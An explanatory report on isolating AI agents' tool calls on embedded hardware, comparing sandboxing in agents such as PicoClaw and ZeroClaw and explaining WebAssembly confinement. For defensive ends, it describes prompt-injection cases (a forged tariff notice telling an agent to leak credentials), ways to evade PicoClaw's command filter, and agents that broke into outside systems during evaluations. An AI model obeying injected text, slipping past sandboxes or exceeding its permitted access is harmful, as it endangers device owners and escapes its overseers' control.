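# Isolating the tool calls of AI agents on embedded and edge hardware

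## What is an agent's tool call, and what must its isolation prevent?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program called the agent runtime, which passes context to the model, reads the model's output and carries out the requests in it. The model only produces text, so if that text contains a request for a temperature reading, the runtime has to take the reading. Each such request is a tool call. Isolation means the barriers that keep a tool call, and any code it starts, away from everything on the device that the call does not need.

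Isolating tool calls is routine on a server, where the operator puts the tools in a container or a virtual machine and relies on the operating system and the processor to keep them separate. Embedded devices (thermostats, locks, meters, pumps) often have no hardware that separates one program from another, so most of their isolation has to come from software. Many also have less memory than a single photograph takes up.

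The running example is a home heating controller, a single cheap chip wired to the boiler. Its agent can read the room temperature, switch the boiler's on/off relay, send a message to the household, and load a heating schedule that a model has written as a small program. Even on a device this ordinary, a wrong call can leave the pipes frozen or the boiler running all week in an empty house.

### The agent loop

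*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and gives the loop as a short algorithm. Suppose someone texts the controller that the family will be back on Sunday evening and would like the house warm.

1. The runtime gathers the context: standing instructions, a description of every tool, whatever it has stored about the household, the earlier conversation and the new message.
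2. It sends all of this to the model as one list of messages.
3. The model returns output. The runtime appends the output to the list and parses it, and if it finds a tool call it picks out the tool's name and the arguments.
4. The runtime runs the tool and appends the result, say 14.5 °C, to the same list.
5. The longer list goes back to the model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its maximum number of rounds, and then the runtime sends the household an answer.

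Tool calls are fairly easy to parse. Since 2023, according to *AutoEDA* (2025), models have been able to output them as structured data in a format the developer sets in advance. The format determines only a call's structure, so a well-formed call can still specify a foolish action.

Nothing physical happens before step 4. By step 5, the tool's result is in the same list as the family's request and the standing instructions. The model cannot reliably distinguish them, which causes many of the problems described below.

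On small devices the loop usually spans two machines. Language models need far more computing power than a thermostat has, so they typically run on servers and agents reach them over the network, as *Agent Lightning* (2025), a paper on training agents, notes. The tools have to stay on the device with the relay, but the runtime can be on the device, a hub or the server. In each case, the relay receives a tool name with arguments, or a piece of code, and the device has no access to the reasoning behind it. Protection on the device therefore has to work from the call and the code alone.

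### Fixed tools and generated tools

Reading the temperature, switching the relay and sending a message are fixed tools, meaning functions in the device's own software for which the model supplies only the arguments. An attacker or a malfunctioning model can misuse a fixed tool only through those arguments and through the timing and frequency of the calls. The relay accepts only "on" or "off", so the worst anyone can do with it is leave it on too long, leave it off in a frost, or switch it so often that it wears out. A programmer can list these cases and write a check for each. But the checks depend on the tool's own code being sound. If the message tool copies text into a buffer without checking its length, an attacker who controls the text may be able to write to other parts of memory.

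The schedule is different because it arrives as code. People want rules such as "start earlier if it is below freezing, and skip Sunday unless somebody answers the message", and such rules are programs. A table of times and temperatures would be enough for many homes, and loading it would be one more fixed tool with a long argument. The controller's schedule is instead a generated tool, which is code that a model wrote and that reached the device after it was shipped. It can contain any instruction, so no programmer can list its bad cases in advance.

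Some recent designs for edge devices (devices that do their computing near the user instead of in a data centre) depend on generated tools. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) studies a design in which a large model on a server receives the user's request, selects the functions the program will need and writes a Python script. The device runs the script from start to finish, calling a small local model only for steps that require interpreting data. If the script fails, the device sends an error report to the server. *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes a system in which a server model first proposes tasks, then writes the code in small batches. A validator on the device returns errors to the model, which gets a limited number of retries. The paper describes this validation as a check for correctness and feasibility, but code can pass such a check,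 fit the memory budget and do its stated job while also doing something outside that job.

The device cannot rely on inspecting code for anything suspicious before running it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the runtime can examine a call and its arguments, but cannot observe what another process does once control passes to it. A related NVIDIA post adds that attackers can word their prompts so that the resulting code gets past filters, and concludes that code from a model is untrusted output and needs a sandbox. This advice concerns agents that write software on developers' computers, but it applies reasonably well to the controller, because a runtime that has jumped into a generated schedule monitors nothing until the schedule returns.

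### Where harmful calls come from

The most ordinary source of bad calls is model error, which needs no attacker. *Device Context Protocol* (2026), a proposal for connecting language models to very small devices, lists calls to tools that do not exist, arguments out of range and confusion of units. In its example, a user asks for the temperature to go up to 72, meaning Fahrenheit, and the model sometimes sends 72 to a device that expects Celsius. The call is well formed, but if the heating controller's schedule now holds 72 °C as its target, the room will never get there and the relay will never switch off. Device makers can defend against this, but according to the proposal, each of them has to write the defence from scratch.

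Prompt injection needs an attacker, but not one with access to the device. The attacker puts text in data the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. A bare number from a temperature sensor leaves little room for this. But the runtime might also put the energy supplier's tariff notice into the context so that the schedule can avoid expensive hours. If somebody has added a line to the notice telling heating assistants to send their stored credentials to a certain address, the model may obey it. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) state in *AgenTEE* that a language model cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input. Pirch and colleagues compare the problem to one solved in processors years ago by marking areas of memory as either data or executable code. Natural language has no equivalent marking that holds up under attack.

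A third party may also supply the malicious tool itself. Popular agents can install "skills", which are packages of written instructions that sometimes include programs. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces with more than a million skills, and cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. A malicious skill's program may be hostile, and its description enters the agent's context, where it can act as a prompt injection before anyone runs the program. A homeowner who adds a downloaded driver for a new radiator valve takes the same risk.

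Lastly, an agent may act outside its instructions without anyone prompting it to. OpenAI (in an August 2026 technical report) and Anthropic (in a July 2026 disclosure) both acknowledged that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations.

It would be convenient to treat these as separate problems with separate cures, and for the model's developer they are. The device cannot tell them apart. A relay command that stems from a misread unit is the same string of bytes as one that stems from a forged tariff notice. Pirch and colleagues draw the natural conclusion and treat the model as completely untrusted, in the way an operating system treats its users: the kernel enforces its limits whether the user is honest, careless or the victim of a fraud. Their experiments support them. They ran sixteen attacks against four widely used open-source agent runtimes. No runtime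 withstood them all, and one fell to every single attack. When they repeated the attacks on one runtime with two other models, those models carried out most of them without objection. (All of this took place on virtual machines with 16 GB of memory, so it is evidence about agents and not about small devices.)

Isolation can limit the damage an agent's tool calls do, but it can't prevent mistakes that fall within the agent's permissions. An agent that heats a house must be allowed to set the temperature, even if its model is completely untrusted. If 23 °C is a permitted setting, no barrier on the device can detect that it is the wrong setting for a particular Tuesday.

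### What isolation has to prevent

The damage comes in four kinds, and a mechanism that stops one may do nothing about the others.

A tool must not write outside the memory it has been given. In *SoK*, a review of 211 research works on splitting software into compartments, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) call this integrity and treat it as a prerequisite for every other property. The reason is clear on a microcontroller, where the chip's peripherals commonly appear as addresses in memory. Code that can write to any address can switch the boiler without calling the relay function, which bypasses any permission check in that function.

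Isolation must also control which peripherals a tool may use, which network hosts it may contact, and with what arguments. The heating schedule needs the thermometer and the relay, but it should not be able to message strangers. Confining a tool's memory is not enough, because a useful tool has to reach something outside itself, and it could misuse any function the device offers it. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe the typical failure, the confused deputy, in which a trusted component with broad rights does something harmful because a less trusted one asked it to. A message function that sends any text to any number for any caller is open to this failure.

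A tool must also not use up the device's time and resources. In work on small boards without agents, *TinyContainer* (Buil, Gaber et al., 2026) shows that this can happen even when memory isolation works. Its test ran three programs in WebAssembly, a portable bytecode whose programs can reach only their own memory and the functions the host gives them. Two of the programs did a few milliseconds of work and returned; the third never returned. With a plain WebAssembly runtime, which does no scheduling of its own, the endless program blocked the other two for good. With another runtime, a scheduler interrupted the program but gave it a new turn each round, so it kept using processor time. TinyContainer starts a timer before every call, and it killed the program the first time it overran. In the heating controller, if an endless loop in the schedule keeps the thermostat code from running while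 the relay is on, the boiler stays on. Memory, battery charge and radio time can run out in much the same way.

The last aim is secrecy, which means that a tool must not read data it does not need. The controller holds the household's messages, a Wi-Fi password and the key it uses to log in to the model's server. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with no credentials or a minimal set, and adding only those the task requires. Secrecy also depends on combinations of permissions, which people often overlook. A month of indoor temperatures shows when the house is empty, and a tool that can both read the thermometer and reach the internet can publish that information without accessing any memory outside its own.

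### Sandbox and safebox

The discussion so far assumes that the device needs protection from the tool, but sometimes the tool needs protection from the device, which calls for different mechanisms. Lefeuvre and colleagues use "sandbox" for an environment that reduces the privileges of untrusted code to protect the rest of the system, and "safebox" for one that reduces the privileges of the rest of the system to protect the code and data inside. They use "mutual distrust" for arrangements in which each side has to be protected from the other.

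The generated schedule needs a sandbox. Suppose the energy supplier also ships a pricing model to the controller and does not want the homeowner, or malware in the controller's operating system, to copy it. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because the host can read everything inside it. Buil and colleagues acknowledge that TinyContainer provides a sandbox but no safebox, so a customer who loads a valuable machine-learning model onto the device has to trust the host with it. Abdollahi and colleagues list what an agent may need to hide from the host, including its system prompt, the model's weights, the stored intermediate state of a conversation and the login keys of outside services. They argue that software-only isolation cannot protect these from the operating system, which is why safeboxes for agents generally rely on hardware.

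Sandboxes and safeboxes also differ in their trusted computing base, meaning all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A software sandbox's trusted computing base normally includes the device's operating system, which a safebox is meant to exclude. However, a safebox does not restrain what is inside it. An agent that has accepted a forged tariff notice will switch the relay just as readily from inside a safebox, and nobody outside will be able to inspect it to see why.

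### Three classes of device

How much of this a device can manage depends first on its size. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, Ersue and Keranen, 2014), better known as RFC 7228, provides the usual classification for the smallest devices, sorting them into Classes 0 to 2 by memory and code storage. A revision with the same title (Bormann, 2026) keeps those limits and adds larger classes. The internet's standards body approved the revision for publication on 9 July 2026 (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026).

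| Device | Working memory (RAM) | Code storage (flash) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, Class 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB | ATtiny |
| Microcontroller, Class 1 | about 10 KiB | about 100 KiB | STM32F103CB |
| Microcontroller, Class 2 | about 50 KiB | about 250 KiB | STM32F103RC |
| Microcontroller, Class 3 | about 100 KiB | 500–1,000 KiB | STM32F103RG |
| Microcontroller, Class 4 | 300–1,000 KiB | 1,000–2,000 KiB | STM32F745 |
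| Small Linux device, Class 10 | 32–128 MiB, sometimes 16 | 4–16 MiB | home router |
| Small Linux board, Class 15 | 0.5–1 GiB | rarely a limit | Raspberry Pi |
| Phone, Class 16 | 1–4 GiB | rarely a limit | smartphone |

A microcontroller is a single chip that combines a processor, memory and peripherals. Bormann and colleagues expect Class 0 devices to reach the internet only through a larger machine, and write that nobody can secure them comprehensively in the traditional sense. An agent's tool calls to these devices must therefore be isolated on that larger machine, the gateway. Class 1 and 2 devices can communicate on a network themselves but have little spare capacity. *Device Context Protocol* estimates that even a minimal server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, needs 80 to 120 KB of code plus tens of kilobytes of working memory.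 That is too much for the many household chips with 32 to 64 KB of flash, even without a sandbox. Class 4 devices have more room, and Bormann considers them comfortable enough for a JavaScript interpreter. The heating controller belongs near the bottom of Class 4, and its chip might resemble those on Buil and colleagues' boards, which have a 64 MHz processor, 256 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. Waiting for bigger chips is unlikely to help much. According to both editions of the terminology, progress in chipmaking in this market tends to go into lower cost and power use more than into computing power.

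Small Linux boards and routers run a general-purpose operating system, with separate processes and file permissions. Phones do too, as do boards with an accelerator for neural networks, and these can have enough memory to hold a small language model of their own. (The memory figure for phones is already on the low side; many current models have more.)

The sharpest division in the table is between the microcontrollers and everything below them. Linux boards and phones have a memory management unit (MMU), which the table does not list. It translates every address a program uses into a physical address, using tables that the operating system controls. Each process therefore has its own address space and cannot even refer to another process's memory. Microcontrollers have no MMU. Some have a memory protection unit (MPU), which does not translate addresses. All code on these chips shares one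 set of addresses, and the MPU checks each access against a short list of regions and their access rights, such as "read only" or "no execution". Other microcontrollers have neither unit, so a generated schedule in native machine code can write to any address, including the relay's.

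## How do agents on small devices confine their tools today?

Most of the small agents that appeared in 2026 follow OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that clears its owner's inbox, manages a calendar and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw needs more than 1 GB of memory, according to Sipeed's *PicoClaw* (2026), which introduces a smaller rival. That is too much for a router or for most of the boards in the table above. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the agent's sandbox is optional, and tools run directly on the host when it is off.

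The smaller agents can still run commands and control hardware, so each needed its own way to keep tools away from the rest of the device. Agents on Linux boards can use the kernel's existing barriers. Microcontrollers have no such kernel, so their protection depends mostly on which tools the agent is given.

### PicoClaw checks the text of a command

PicoClaw comes from Sipeed, a Shenzhen company that makes cheap boards and cameras. CNX Software's *PicoClaw ultra-lightweight personal AI Assistant runs on just 10MB of RAM* (2026) gives an example of the hardware it runs on, the LicheeRV Nano, which costs about $15 and has 256 MB of memory. Sipeed still advertises a footprint below 10 MB but acknowledges that recent builds may use 10 to 20 MB. Both figures are well within the board's memory.

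PicoClaw's oldest barrier is a workspace, a single directory that the agent should not read or write outside. According to a documentation page hosted by Mintlify, the file tools turn the requested path into an absolute one, refuse it if it lies outside the workspace, then follow any symbolic links (files that point to other files) and check the result again. This works fairly well for a fixed tool such as "read file", because the tool receives the path as an argument and opens the file itself.

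Shell commands are much harder to check, because the argument is a small program. PicoClaw compares the text of each command with a list of forbidden patterns. The Mintlify page lists 31, including patterns for deletion, disk formatting, `sudo` and downloads piped into a shell. PicoClaw then searches the command for absolute paths and refuses any outside the workspace. A command that passes can run for up to 60 seconds. After that, PicoClaw signals the process and its children to stop, waits two seconds and kills any that are still running.

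Suppose the household moves its heating controller to one of these boards, and the agent receives a forged tariff notice with instructions to wipe the stored schedules. The deletion pattern catches `rm -rf` but misses `rm --recursive --force`, which does the same thing. To do more, an attacker can have the agent write a Python file into the workspace, which the rules allow, and then run `python3 tidy.py`. That command contains no forbidden word or absolute path, but the script can assemble any path when it runs. A longer list of patterns would stop the first attack but do little against the second.

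Outsiders found such gaps early. OSV's *CVE-2026-36045* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers PicoClaw up to version 0.1.2, whose list had only eight patterns, and rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10. In *fix(security): harden sandbox*, project contributor AlexanderGalkin95 reported six problems in the shell, file and web tools and proposed 637 lines of changes, including patterns for the long form of `rm` and for code passed to Python on the command line. The proposal is now closed, apparently without being merged. Its better part was probably support for an allowlist, which makes the agent refuse every command its owner has not approved. But if the allowlist includes `python3`, the agent can still run unapproved commands through Python.

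An attacker can also bypass a check through timing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16082* (2026) describes a race condition in the command tool, in versions up to 0.2.9, that lets an attacker with local access change something between the check and the use. The flaw is rated low to medium severity, depending on the scoring system. A bot closed the report as "not planned".

### What a Linux kernel can enforce

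The kernel can confine tools better because it acts when a program attempts something, whatever led to the attempt. On Linux, a process must make a system call to open a file, send a packet or start another process, and three kernel mechanisms restrict what those calls can do.

Namespaces change what a process can see. Each process belongs to a set of them, including one for the file system, one for the list of running processes and one for the network, and the kernel answers its requests using only that set. Bubblewrap is the usual tool for setting up such an environment on a small machine. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, Bubblewrap starts the program in a new, empty file system held in memory, and whoever launches it adds back the directories the program needs. A program in a new network namespace with no outside connection cannot reach the network. The Python file in the example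 above could still assemble the path to the Wi-Fi password, but there would be no file at that path.

Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. The launcher attaches a short filter program, which the kernel runs at every call to determine whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Docker's default filter blocks around 40 to 50 calls, including those for loading kernel extensions and tracing other processes, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. The filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer to a file name. It can therefore forbid opening files altogether but cannot forbid opening one particular file.

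Landlock restricts which files a process can access. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and the rights it wants to keep in each, such as reading or writing, and then applies the restrictions to itself. From then on, the kernel blocks any other access of the kinds the list covers, both for that process and for any process it starts, and neither can undo the restrictions. This doesn't require administrator rights, so a runtime can start a child process that applies Landlock to itself before running the model's command.

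On Linux, restrictions on files also limit access to hardware. Programs normally reach a board's pins and buses through special files in `/dev`, so a generated script that cannot open the file for the relay's bus cannot switch the relay. A fourth mechanism, control groups, caps the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs may use. These caps limit the harm from an endless loop, but they do not stop a program from escaping, because it still makes its calls to the same kernel (shayon.dev).

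All of these mechanisms depend on the processor, with the help of the MMU, to keep programs from crossing into the kernel. On a microcontroller without such protection, the confined code could overwrite the namespaces and rule lists in memory, or bypass system calls altogether. Special builds of Linux run on some chips without an MMU, but they have the same weakness. The smallest chips have too little memory for Linux.

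Running Linux does not guarantee that these sandboxing mechanisms are available, because whoever builds the kernel can leave options out. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, as CRUX's *bubblewrap* explains, or else must be installed to run with administrator rights. Landlock needs Linux 5.13 or later. A cheap board on the vendor's old kernel may lack both user namespaces and Landlock.

### PicoClaw's main process stays outside

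PicoClaw added support for isolation in version 0.2.6, dated 8 April 2026 in CNB's *PicoClaw v0.2.6* (2026), but the version's list of changes gives no further detail about it. The fullest account is an anonymous course page, *Deep-Dive DD-17 — PicoClaw*, so the details should be treated with some caution. According to that page, PicoClaw can now start child processes inside Bubblewrap on Linux, but the main process runs without a sandbox on every platform.

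Bubblewrap can contain shell commands, including the Python file from the earlier example, because they run as child processes. It doesn't contain the built-in tools, which are functions in the main program. These include the tools that make PicoClaw unusual, which read and write directly on I²C, SPI and serial connections, the wires that link a board to its sensors and relays. No namespace separates the built-in tools from the stored login keys. The project has about 218,000 lines of code, according to the course page, while Sipeed calls the codebase intentionally small. Not all of that code ends up in the main process of a given build, but any code that does is part of the trusted computing base.

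The hardware tools accept only valid I²C addresses, limit each transfer to 256 bytes on I²C and 4,096 on SPI, and refuse to write unless the call contains `confirm: true`. The format suggests that the model fills in this field itself, along with the other arguments. If so, the field protects against a careless call but not against a model that is following an injected instruction. According to the course page, a compromised agent can also read sensors without confirmation.

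Agents on larger machines have the same gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in tools, so Anthropic recommends running the entire agent inside an outer sandbox. PicoClaw's owner can similarly run it in a container, as the Mintlify page recommends. But if the container has access to the relay's bus, so does everything inside it.

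Many of PicoClaw's reported flaws are outside its command tool. The Nixpkgs security tracker, which matches published vulnerabilities to software packages, lists 14 entries for PicoClaw. In one, the tool for fetching web pages could reach addresses that should have been blocked, which in a home might include the router's settings page. In two others, PicoClaw did not properly check who was allowed to give it instructions in a group chat. Developers have patched some of these flaws, and bots have closed other reports for inactivity. Sipeed warns users not to deploy PicoClaw in production before version 1.0.

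### ZeroClaw puts the kernel first

PicoClaw originally used the same pattern list to decide whether a tool may run and to limit what it can reach. ZeroClaw, a similar agent written in Rust, uses a policy for the first and a separate mechanism for the second, as described in ZeroClaw's *Sandboxing*. *Sandboxing* from nullclaw, another small agent, explains that both are needed because once an attacker gets past an allowlist, the commands run with all of the agent's own permissions.

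ZeroClaw's automatic setting for choosing a sandbox tries Landlock first, then Bubblewrap, then Firejail (an older sandboxing program), then Docker. If it finds none of them, it runs the tools with no sandbox. It logs which ones it tried, but a log entry on an unattended device is easy to miss, so it is safer to name a mechanism in the settings and check that it is working.

With the sandbox on, a tool can read the workspace, the system's programs and libraries, and the configuration files in `/etc`. It can write only to the workspace and a temporary directory. ZeroClaw also withholds the runtime's environment variables, where programs often keep login keys, unless the owner allows a specific one. Since `/dev` is not among these directories, a generated heating schedule running as a sandboxed script should not be able to open the relay's bus. To switch the relay, the script would need either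 an extra permission or a fixed tool outside the sandbox that does it for the script.

By default, a sandboxed tool in ZeroClaw can contact any server, because Landlock, its first choice of sandbox, does not restrict network access as ZeroClaw uses it. Newer kernels let Landlock limit which TCP ports a program uses, but not which servers it contacts. A malicious script that cannot touch the relay can therefore still send out the temperature log from the workspace. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network, because a compromised agent with network access can leak any file it can read, and one with free access to files can probably find a way to reach the network. Bubblewrap and Firejail can block network access for ZeroClaw if the owner configures them to. Docker can too, but it adds 100 to 500 milliseconds each time a container starts. That delay would hardly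 matter when controlling a boiler, but a board with 64 MB of memory has little room for Docker.

In its default "supervised" mode, ZeroClaw's policy requires a person's approval for medium-risk operations and blocks high-risk ones. The policy also has fields for permitted commands and for a maximum number of actions per hour, according to a Mintlify page on the project. The hourly maximum is crude, but it is one of the few controls here that would help prevent an agent from wearing out a relay by switching it constantly.

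Requiring approval works poorly for a heating controller because the agent makes many of its decisions while the household is asleep or away. A request sent at night will either wait until the pipes are cold or lead the owner to turn requests off. ZeroClaw's "full" mode sensibly drops approvals and the workspace limit first, while keeping the forbidden paths, forbidden commands and kernel sandbox in force. A "YOLO" setting removes the sandbox as well, for people who accept the risk.

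### MimiClaw and zclaw offer only fixed tools

An agent on a microcontroller can use none of these layers. MimiClaw is a C program that runs on FreeRTOS, a very small operating system that divides processor time among tasks. In its ordinary configuration, FreeRTOS gives each task its own stack and priority but no private memory. The code for talking to the model, parsing its reply and running every tool shares one address space with the Wi-Fi password and the key for the model's server.

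MimiClaw protects the device by giving the model a short list of built-in tools and no shell. As long as the C code is correct, a prompt injection can only choose among those tools and supply their arguments. It cannot run a script with a command like `python3 tidy.py`. For a controller that only has to read a thermometer and switch a relay, this is stronger protection than PicoClaw's pattern list provides on a far more capable board.

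The protection has no second layer, however. If an attacker has influenced the model's reply, a single unchecked copy of that text can give them control of the whole chip. On a Linux board, an attacker who exploited the same mistake in a sandboxed child process would still have to get past the kernel. A short list of tools can also be unsafe, because one tool that makes web requests to any address is enough to send out anything in the agent's context.

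The agent zclaw also limits which hardware pins the model may switch. One microcontroller pin might drive a relay while the next connects the chip to the flash memory that holds its program, and switching the second can crash the device. A function that accepts any pin number relies on the model to avoid such pins. With the limit in place, the tool checks that the number is permitted before it touches the hardware, so a mistaken or malicious call to any other pin fails.

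Such a check doesn't limit how long or how often the model switches a permitted pin. It also runs inside the tool function, so it restricts the model but not other code on the chip. This is mostly acceptable when the device uses only fixed tools, because the developer supplies all of that code, but not when the device loads a program written by a model.

### PycoClaw and ESPClaw rely on script interpreters

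PycoClaw and ESPClaw add scripting to the same class of hardware. PycoClaw builds on MicroPython, a compact version of Python for microcontrollers, and ESPClaw on Lua, a small language designed for embedding in other programs. A model can write either language fluently, and the device can run the result without a compiler, so an interpreter is an obvious choice for running the generated heating schedule.

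An interpreter provides some protection. It reads and carries out each instruction itself, so the script never runs as machine code, and it checks, for example, that a list has a tenth element before fetching it. An ordinary script therefore cannot overrun a buffer as faulty C can, and a mistake usually produces an error message that the runtime can send back to the model. But the designers of these languages meant to protect programmers from their own mistakes, and a hostile script can do harm without making any.

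In MicroPython, a script can escape confinement with an ordinary import. A script that begins with `import machine` can control pins and buses, and on common builds the same module offers `machine.mem32`, which reads or writes a 32-bit word at any address. One line can set the relay's register or read the Wi-Fi password from memory. The network and file modules are just as easy to import. Running the script with an empty set of global names does not help, because MicroPython still provides its built-in functions and the `import` statement. The dependable way to remove a module is to build the firmware without it, but if the agent runtime is a MicroPython program in the same interpreter, it loses the module too.

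Sharing an interpreter also causes problems that are harder to notice. All MicroPython code on the device normally uses one heap, the pool of memory for new objects, so a schedule that builds an enormous list can leave the thermostat code unable to allocate memory. Modules are shared too, so a script can import the runtime's messaging module and replace its `send` function with one that copies every message to a stranger. The replacement stays in place after the script finishes.

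Scripts also have no time limit. `while True: pass` runs until something outside the script stops it. A hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip unless the software resets it regularly, can end the loop, but a script with access to `machine` can keep resetting the watchdog itself. Restarting also interrupts everything else on the chip, and the loop can return if the schedule loads again at every start.

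Lua gives the host program considerably more control. A C program that embeds Lua can do the following:

- create a separate interpreter state for each script, so that scripts do not share variables;
- open only the standard libraries it chooses, leaving out those for files and the operating system;
- supply its own memory allocator, which sees every request and can refuse those above a limit;
- install a hook that runs after every so many instructions and can abort the script.

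Together these limits do much of what a sandbox has to do, in a few tens of lines of C. Lua enables none of them by default, and its standard convenience function opens all of the libraries. The host program can also give scripts access to its own functions, and one that writes to any pin would undo most of the benefit. ESPClaw's use of Lua is therefore weak evidence of isolation until someone establishes which of these limits it sets.

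Even a careful host faces three problems. The instruction hook counts only Lua instructions, so it does not fire while a C library function is running, and a badly chosen text search can occupy the processor for a very long time. Lua can also load precompiled bytecode without checking its consistency, so the host has to accept only source text, because malicious bytecode can crash the interpreter or worse. The interpreter is itself C code in the device's shared memory, so one exploitable bug in it gives the script control of the entire chip.

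### Putting the interpreter inside a sandbox

IronClaw, a relative of OpenClaw built for larger machines, suggests a way to keep the convenience of scripts. It runs some of its tools in WebAssembly, where a tool has no access to files, pins or the network until the host adds each function. A MicroPython script starts with access to every module in the firmware, so the developer has to remove those it shouldn't use.

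IronClaw's arrangement covers only tools that run in WebAssembly. Tools that run elsewhere need another form of isolation, as PicoClaw's built-in tools do.

Simon Willison's experiment runs MicroPython itself inside WebAssembly. The model still writes ordinary Python, but the interpreter has its own block of memory, so a bug in the interpreter can corrupt only that block and not the host's memory. The host can cap the block's size, and many WebAssembly runtimes can also stop code that runs too long. An attacker can't use `import machine` to reach real hardware unless the host has provided functions that give access to it.

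Running a Python interpreter inside a WebAssembly runtime adds little noticeable overhead on a server. On the heating controller's chip, the runtime, the complete interpreter and the script would all have to fit in 256 KB of memory, and the chip might have to run one interpreter inside another. Compiling the schedule directly to WebAssembly on another machine avoids the need for a Python interpreter on the chip. Neither IronClaw nor Willison's experiment is evidence that running Python inside WebAssembly works on a microcontroller.

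### How much testing there has been

Outsiders have examined PicoClaw far more than the other small agents here, but only through individual bug reports and one contributor's audit. There seem to be no independent security tests of MimiClaw, zclaw, PycoClaw or ESPClaw, and the claims for ZeroClaw's sandbox come from its own developers. PicoClaw's longer list of known flaws therefore doesn't show that it is less safe than an agent nobody has examined. The closest to a systematic test of agent runtimes is still the one by Pirch and colleagues, which did not involve small devices.

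The table compares the designs. For the four microcontroller agents, the last column is based on how FreeRTOS, MicroPython and Lua normally work, not on attacks against the agents themselves.

| Agent and device | Type of tool | What confines it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw, small Linux board | Fixed tools, shell commands, scripts | Workspace limit, command patterns, 60-second timeout; reportedly optional Bubblewrap for child processes | Main process and its hardware tools; commands that avoid the patterns when Bubblewrap is off |
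| ZeroClaw, small Linux board | Fixed tools, shell commands, scripts | Approval levels; Landlock, Bubblewrap, Firejail or Docker | Outgoing network by default; everything the service user can reach if no sandbox is available |
| MimiClaw, microcontroller | Fixed tools | Short list of built-in functions | Whole chip if a tool or parser has a memory bug; misuse of permitted tools |
| zclaw, microcontroller | Fixed tools | Limits on which pins the model may switch | Timing and frequency on permitted pins; whole chip after a memory bug |
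| PycoClaw, microcontroller | MicroPython scripts | Interpreter's own checks | Hardware modules, any memory address, shared heap, endless loops |
| ESPClaw, microcontroller | Lua scripts | Interpreter's own checks, plus any limits the host sets | Every function the host provides; memory and time if the host sets no limits |
| IronClaw, larger machine | Some tools in WebAssembly | Separate memory and a chosen set of host functions | Tools outside WebAssembly; misuse of the functions provided |

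## How does WebAssembly confine a tool in software, and what does it cost?

MicroPython includes a function that lets a script write to any address on a chip. WebAssembly has no equivalent, because every address in a WebAssembly program is a position inside the program's own block of memory. The major browser makers introduced the format in 2017 to run code from unknown websites quickly and safely. Its confinement also works on processors without memory protection, which is why it interests microcontroller developers.

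For the heating controller, the model would write a schedule in a language such as C or Rust. A compiler on a server would turn it into a module, which is a file of bytecode with a list of the outside functions it needs. The controller would receive the module, and a WebAssembly runtime (a separate program from the agent runtime) would load and execute it.

### Validation and linear memory

The runtime validates the schedule before running it, without checking what the program is for. WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it. The bytecode declares enough types for a validator to work out the types of the values on the stack at every point without running the code. If an addition expects two 32-bit integers and the code would leave a floating-point number there, the runtime rejects the module. It also rejects any jump that doesn't go to the start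 of a loop or the end of a block, and that loop or block must contain the jump. A module cannot contain machine instructions because the format has no way to represent them.

The runtime then gives the module its linear memory, a continuous block of bytes numbered from zero. If the block starts at address *L* on the chip, byte *N* of the schedule's memory is at *L* + *N*. The block's initial size is a whole number of pages, normally 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) each, and the program can request more.

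### The bounds check

A program can still compute a position beyond the end of its block, by mistake or on purpose, so something has to test each read and write. The rule is:

address + offset + access size ≤ memory length

The program computes the address as it runs. The offset is a constant in the instruction, typically the position of a field inside a record, and the access size is the number of bytes to read or write.

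Suppose the schedule has one page of memory, or 65,536 bytes, and tries to read 4 bytes at address 65,530 with an offset of 4. The read would start at byte 65,534 and end at 65,538, which is past the limit. The runtime must trap, which means it stops the module and reports an error to the host, even though the first two bytes are inside the block. If the address were 65,528, the read would end at exactly 65,536 and the runtime would allow it.

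On a 32-bit chip, the addition can wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If the address and offset add up to 4,294,967,294, adding an access size of 4 gives 2, which passes the test. But the chip would start reading two bytes before the block, in memory that does not belong to the tool. A safe test subtracts the access size from the memory length and checks that the starting position is no greater than the result, provided that the memory is at least as long as the access.

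### Function calls, the stack and imports

WebAssembly also restricts where a program can jump, because confining reads and writes would achieve little if the program could jump into the middle of the relay driver. Most calls name a fixed function, which the validator can check in advance. Indirect calls are harder to check because the program chooses the function as it runs, as a schedule might choose between a weekday plan and a weekend plan. In ordinary C, the choice is a memory address, and an attacker who overwrites it can send the processor anywhere. A WebAssembly program holds only an index into a table of permitted functions. The runtime checks that the index is within the table and that the function there takes and returns the types the caller expects. The table lies outside linear memory, so the program cannot edit it.

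WebAssembly also protects return addresses. In C, the address to return to after a function call usually sits close to the function's own arrays, so writing past the end of an array can replace the return address. A compiler that targets WebAssembly splits the call stack in two. It puts arrays and anything else the program can point to on a data stack inside linear memory, while return addresses stay on an execution stack outside it.

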